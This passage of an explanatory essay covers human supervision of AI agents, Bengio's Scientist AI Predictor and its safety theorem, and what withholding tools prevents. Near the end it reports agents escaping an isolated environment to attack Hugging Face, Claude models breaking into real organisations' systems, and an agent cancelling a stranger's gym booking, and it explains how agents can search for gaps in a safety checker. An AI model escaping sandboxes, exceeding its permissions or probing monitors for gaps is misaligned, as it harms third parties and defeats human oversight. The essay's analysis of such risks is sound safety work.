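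Experienced users also switch from approving actions to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of steps at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. This kind of supervision works well when mistakes develop slowly or people can undo them, but nobody can interrupt a database deletion that takes less than a second.

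People outside the software industry have had less practice supervising agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an imaginary agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 requests for these seven actions, or 40%. Nearly a third of those approvals were for a harmless call to the airport, and excluding it lowers the approval rate to 32%. No real money or messages were at risk, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

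An obvious remedy is to ask less often, so that people pay attention when it matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Yan got less encouraging results from another group, who set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw fewer requests than the first group, but approved 67% of the ones that went too far. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them.

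### Twice the output, half the comments

Programmers also review an agent's code before adding it to the product. This review is slower and more thorough than clicking on a permission request, and companies have kept records of it for years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. In April 2026, the number of code changes completed per developer reached twice its earlier level. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

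By then there were 3.1 times as many changes in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

Human review had limited how much faster the company could work, as Amdahl's law describes, and the company got past that limit by letting more code through without it. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold.

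The steady rate of reversals is evidence against the fear that quality would collapse. It suggests that much of the earlier human review had caught little, or that the automated reviewers caught the problems people would have found. But He and colleagues warn that the rate of reversals is a short-term measure that does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit what its developers could spend on it, so other companies may see smaller gains.

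*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar change in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Some developers have stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore".

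One proposal is for independent auditors to question developers about their work, with the developers answering without AI help, and for a company to pause any release its developers can't explain. In terms of Amdahl's law, the audits would deliberately add back some of the human time.

### Specialists and slow organisations

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied to Branwen that tools and agents will specialise instead of competing. He expected people to build agents and did not think humans must always be in the loop. But he argued that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. On this view, the predictor supplies most of the capability, and a light adapter turns it into a chatbot or something else useful. He put the predictor's share of the computing at 99.9% for the models of the time. Developers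 have since used much more computing to train models through trial and error, often with tools, so the share has probably fallen.

Barak's point weakens Branwen's claim that an AI must act to be intelligent, since GPT-3 learned a great deal from text it could not affect. But it gives little support to premise 6, because if building the predictor takes nearly all the resources, anyone who has one needs few more to turn it into an agent.

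Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. The record partly supports them. In February 2026, nearly six years after somebody connected GPT-3 to a command line, agents were still rare outside software development. Even a company that wanted to double its output took ten months to do it, and computing costs kept Dots from most customers until December.

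Slow adoption gives organisations time to decide which actions should still need a person's approval. A hospital might let an agent book appointments but require a pharmacist to approve every prescription. This protects patients only if the hospital employs enough pharmacists to read the prescriptions, and the hospital will need more of them as the agent gets faster.

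## What limiting a system to answers can still achieve

A developer can still build a system that only answers questions, even if customers want agents. The developer can restrict what the system can reach, such as email accounts and databases, or how much it can say, as with the oracle that picks from a short list. The developer can also restrict what the training rewards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, relies mainly on this last restriction in the best current defence of a question-answering AI.

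### Separating claims from facts

Bengio calls his proposed system Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three uses for it: helping scientists, checking AI agents' actions before they take effect, and helping researchers build smarter AI without relying on agents. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", along with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true.

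*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the danger in current systems to their training. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, including that of people who lie, scheme or beg for their lives. They then reward answers that evaluators like, which favours text for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained this way can acquire goals nobody chose. They want to train the Predictor without either step.

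The Predictor learns from labelled records instead of raw text. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are labelled as facts, and nearly everything else is labelled as a claim, with its source and date. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the recorded fact is only that the society wrote this. During training, the Predictor must also estimate whether a claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

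Suppose 80% of a certain type of heater are safe. Every maker of a safe heater says it is safe, but so do 90% of the makers of unsafe ones. A maker's claim then raises the chance that its heater is safe from 80% to only

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 82%.

A pass from a laboratory that passes 95% of safe heaters and 10% of unsafe ones is more informative, and raises the chance that the heater is safe from 80% to about 97%. An ordinary language model can learn these facts too, but its basic training rewards it for predicting what someone will write next about the heater, which may be the maker's slogan.

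For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, generates other statements that might affect the answer. If the question is whether a flight will be late, it might generate "there will be a storm". The Predictor might give a 30% chance of a storm, an 80% chance of a delay if there is a storm and a 10% chance otherwise. These imply a 31% chance of delay, so a direct answer of 60% would be inconsistent, and the training penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether today's leading models are already consistent in this way without that training. Earlier research it cites found that language models broke even simpler rules, such as that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

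### Training that ignores what the answers cause

The dataset stays fixed during training, and the Predictor's score depends on how closely its probabilities match what the data support. Developers are not allowed to use what happened after people read the Predictor's answers as a reason to reward it or to prefer one version of it to another. If a forecast changes the world, the change can enter a later dataset as an ordinary record.

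This removes the incentive that led the newspaper's AI in the earlier example to announce that a bank run was certain, because the Predictor can't raise its score by making events more predictable. But forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each still prove accurate if people read them.

The 2025 proposal avoided this by borrowing the counterfactual oracle's method. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the newspaper printed a particular number. Separate software, the scaffold, then uses a written rule that auditors can inspect to choose which of the accurate numbers to print. A rule favouring the safest outcome would select 10%. The rule still influences whether the bank survives, but depositors and regulators can read it and object.

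The restriction is harder to maintain across an industry. Bengio and colleagues say a developer must not train several Predictors and keep the one whose published forecasts turn out best, because that could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Customers could produce the same effect by choosing the company with the best forecasting record, even if every developer follows the rule.

Most older oracle proposals were ways to contain a machine that might already have goals. Vinge's prisoner wanted to leave the house, so his keepers had to watch what he told them. Bengio and colleagues want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences. Their Predictor resembles Karnofsky's tool, but they also describe the kind of training that should produce such a system.

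They partly answer Yudkowsky's argument that finding good answers requires a powerful search with subgoals of its own. Any planning or creative search would happen in the scaffold, where people can read the code, and the network would only judge the results. They acknowledge that the network might still learn to pursue a goal internally while giving plausible explanations. They expect this to show up in its explanations or as a pattern of errors, but do not claim to have ruled it out.

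### The theorem and its assumptions

A perfect Predictor would give exactly the probabilities that its data support. Real training will stop short of that, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely imperfect training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety check on its answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit.

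They group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are overall from the perfect ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. By the theorem, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* at every step of training. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

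The proof takes only a few lines once *C* and *R* are given. Showing that they are small is the difficult part, and the paper's arguments for this rest on further assumptions.

Its argument about *R* is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users requires the Predictor to let through 100 dangerous replies to each user. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

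The illustration depends heavily on the errors being independent, though. A single fault, such as mistaking polite despair for calm, might lead a Predictor to pass all 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in 10,000 had that fault, the dangerous share would be about one in 10,000, far larger than in the illustration. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors coincide with errors that many Predictors share.

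The argument about *C* is that training never rewards harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It might still favour them by accident if whatever makes them dangerous also makes them easier to reach by ordinary training. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

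Even a perfect Predictor would not make the whole system safe. The safety check withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds by just under that amount. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds of harm by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that the total stays acceptable.

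The guarantee also excludes harm from people who misuse honest answers and from scattered mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It does not cover hostile questions designed to fool the Predictor, several Predictors influencing each other, or agents that somebody builds around a Predictor. "Honest" here means faithful to the data, so if nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is poisonous, an honest Predictor may call it safe.

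### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic account of the project. That August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) said that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

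LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor, and it specifies what the data-preparation software must achieve but not how it would work. The software would have to sort an internet's worth of text into facts and claims. A hospital's table of blood pressures, for example, could count as measurements or as the hospital's claim to have made them. The software should label ambiguous records as claims.

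This caution leaves fewer facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues assume that the truth will usually be the simplest explanation of what many independent sources say. That should work for the location of Paris, but it is less certain to work for whether a patient meant to deceive his doctor, because nobody can observe an intention directly. They suggest testing whether a Predictor's answers stay the same when the wording changes, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x".

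Building the full design will also be expensive, because it does not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. As a cheaper early test, researchers could retrain an existing model with the new method and measure whether it becomes safer or more accurate, though the theorem's guarantee would not apply to the resulting model.

### Honest answers in other people's hands

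An honest answer can help a criminal as much as anyone else. A burglar and an ambulance planner might both ask which part of a city has the slowest emergency response. The safety check could withhold the answer from both, but the planner would then lose useful information. Training the Predictor to be indifferent to what people do with its answers does not prevent this kind of misuse.

Honesty would help more in cases like that of Allan Brooks, who repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his mathematical discovery was real. A Predictor whose training never rewarded pleasing him might have put the probability that it was real close to zero. This would have helped only if he believed the number, but the source he relied on would at least have contradicted the delusion.

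Another objection is that a good Predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, ask how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(goal | do(*a*)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and do(*a*) means that someone takes action *a*. These are the two steps of Karnofsky's agent.

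Bengio accepts this and expects people to use the Predictor in such systems. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software update. The Predictor estimates how likely the update is to fix the problem, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and a written rule decides whether the agent may proceed. In this design, people can read the agent's goal in the scaffold instead of trying to infer it from a neural network.

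However, a program searching for effective actions may also find the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes one such action. But if the agent proposes 5,000 variations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm well enough to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They argue that the definition can be less perfect for the Predictor itself because its training gives it no incentive to look for gaps. An agent whose actions it checks may have an incentive to find them.

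Rival companies will also keep selling agents, so LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first to check them. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of actions proposed by systems such as Claude and Gemini and block any action whose risk is above a threshold. This defence doesn't depend on premise 6, the forecast that AI will stay text-only, but it does depend on companies adopting the check and choosing a sensible threshold. Automatic checks are faster than human ones, and Anthropic already uses one in Claude Code, so companies might well accept another. But a company in a hurry could set the threshold too high.

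### The same model with and without tools

Developers sometimes test a model with and without tools, which gives a rough idea of what withholding tools prevents. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 20.3% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 24.9% with a browser and Python. That July, xAI reported a larger difference for Grok 4, which scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them.

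Without tools, o3 kept about four fifths of its score, and Grok 4 kept about two thirds. If the same were true of dangerous questions, withholding tools would deny a malicious user between a fifth and a third of the correct answers. That is only a rough guide, since newer models may depend on tools more or less than these did, and most exam questions have nothing to do with causing harm.

Tools make a far greater difference to what a model can do without a person's help. Lu and Bengio describe hacking exercises in which Claude models worked on machines that were meant to be offline but had been left connected to the internet by a configuration error. The agents broke into the systems of three real organisations, using basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Without the connection, the same commands could not have reached those organisations.

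In another set of exercises, OpenAI's agents had tools inside an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages there, used it to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If a person had had to relay each item, at 30 seconds apiece, the exchange would have taken about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. That person would also have had many chances to question the attack.

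The incident shows how a sealed environment with tools differs from a text-only system, even if the user sees the same text from both. The environment contains programs whose flaws a model might use to get out.

Tools can also cause trouble in everyday use. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. The user immediately asked it to reverse this, but it couldn't. A text-only chatbot could have told him about the flaw, but he would have had to cancel the stranger's reservation himself, and his reaction suggests he would not have done so.

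Lu and Bengio chose these incidents because something went wrong, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. But in each one, the agent needed tools to do the damage.

### Reach, length and reward

Developers can separately restrict what a system can reach, how much it can output and what its training rewards, and each restriction blocks different routes to harm.

| Route to harm | Restrict what it can reach | Restrict how much it can say | Restrict what training rewards |
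|---|---|---|---|
| Software carries out the text | Closed, if nothing downstream executes the text | Narrowed, though a program can still act on a "yes" | Open |
| A forecast changes events | Open | Open, since one number can be enough | The incentive to steer events goes, but the effect remains |
| Persuasion | The system has to wait for people to come to it | Weakened | Weakened, if training no longer favours text that pleases people |
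| Fraud | The criminal has to send the messages | Mostly closed, since a short list of answers can't supply a false identity | Open, since the criminal has his own motive |
| A vulnerable user trusts bad advice | Open | Narrowed, though one wrong answer can do harm | Less flattery, but honest mistakes remain |
| Expert instructions | Mostly open | Slowed, since many short answers can add up to a plan | Open, and greater accuracy may help an attacker |

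Restricting reach is most useful against harm that requires thousands of quick steps, or that the user would have refused to cause in person. Limiting a chatbot to a short list of possible answers would stop it from writing letters for a fraudster, but it would also prevent it from writing letters for anyone else. Only the restriction on training directly addresses premise 5, because it concerns whether the system has a stake in what readers do.

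Some of the restrictions are also easier to remove than others. A programmer with access to a text-only model can write a harness for it in an afternoon, and can lift a length limit by changing a line of code. Undoing the Predictor's training would take more work, but anyone with a copy of the network and enough computing power could retrain it by rewarding it for results.
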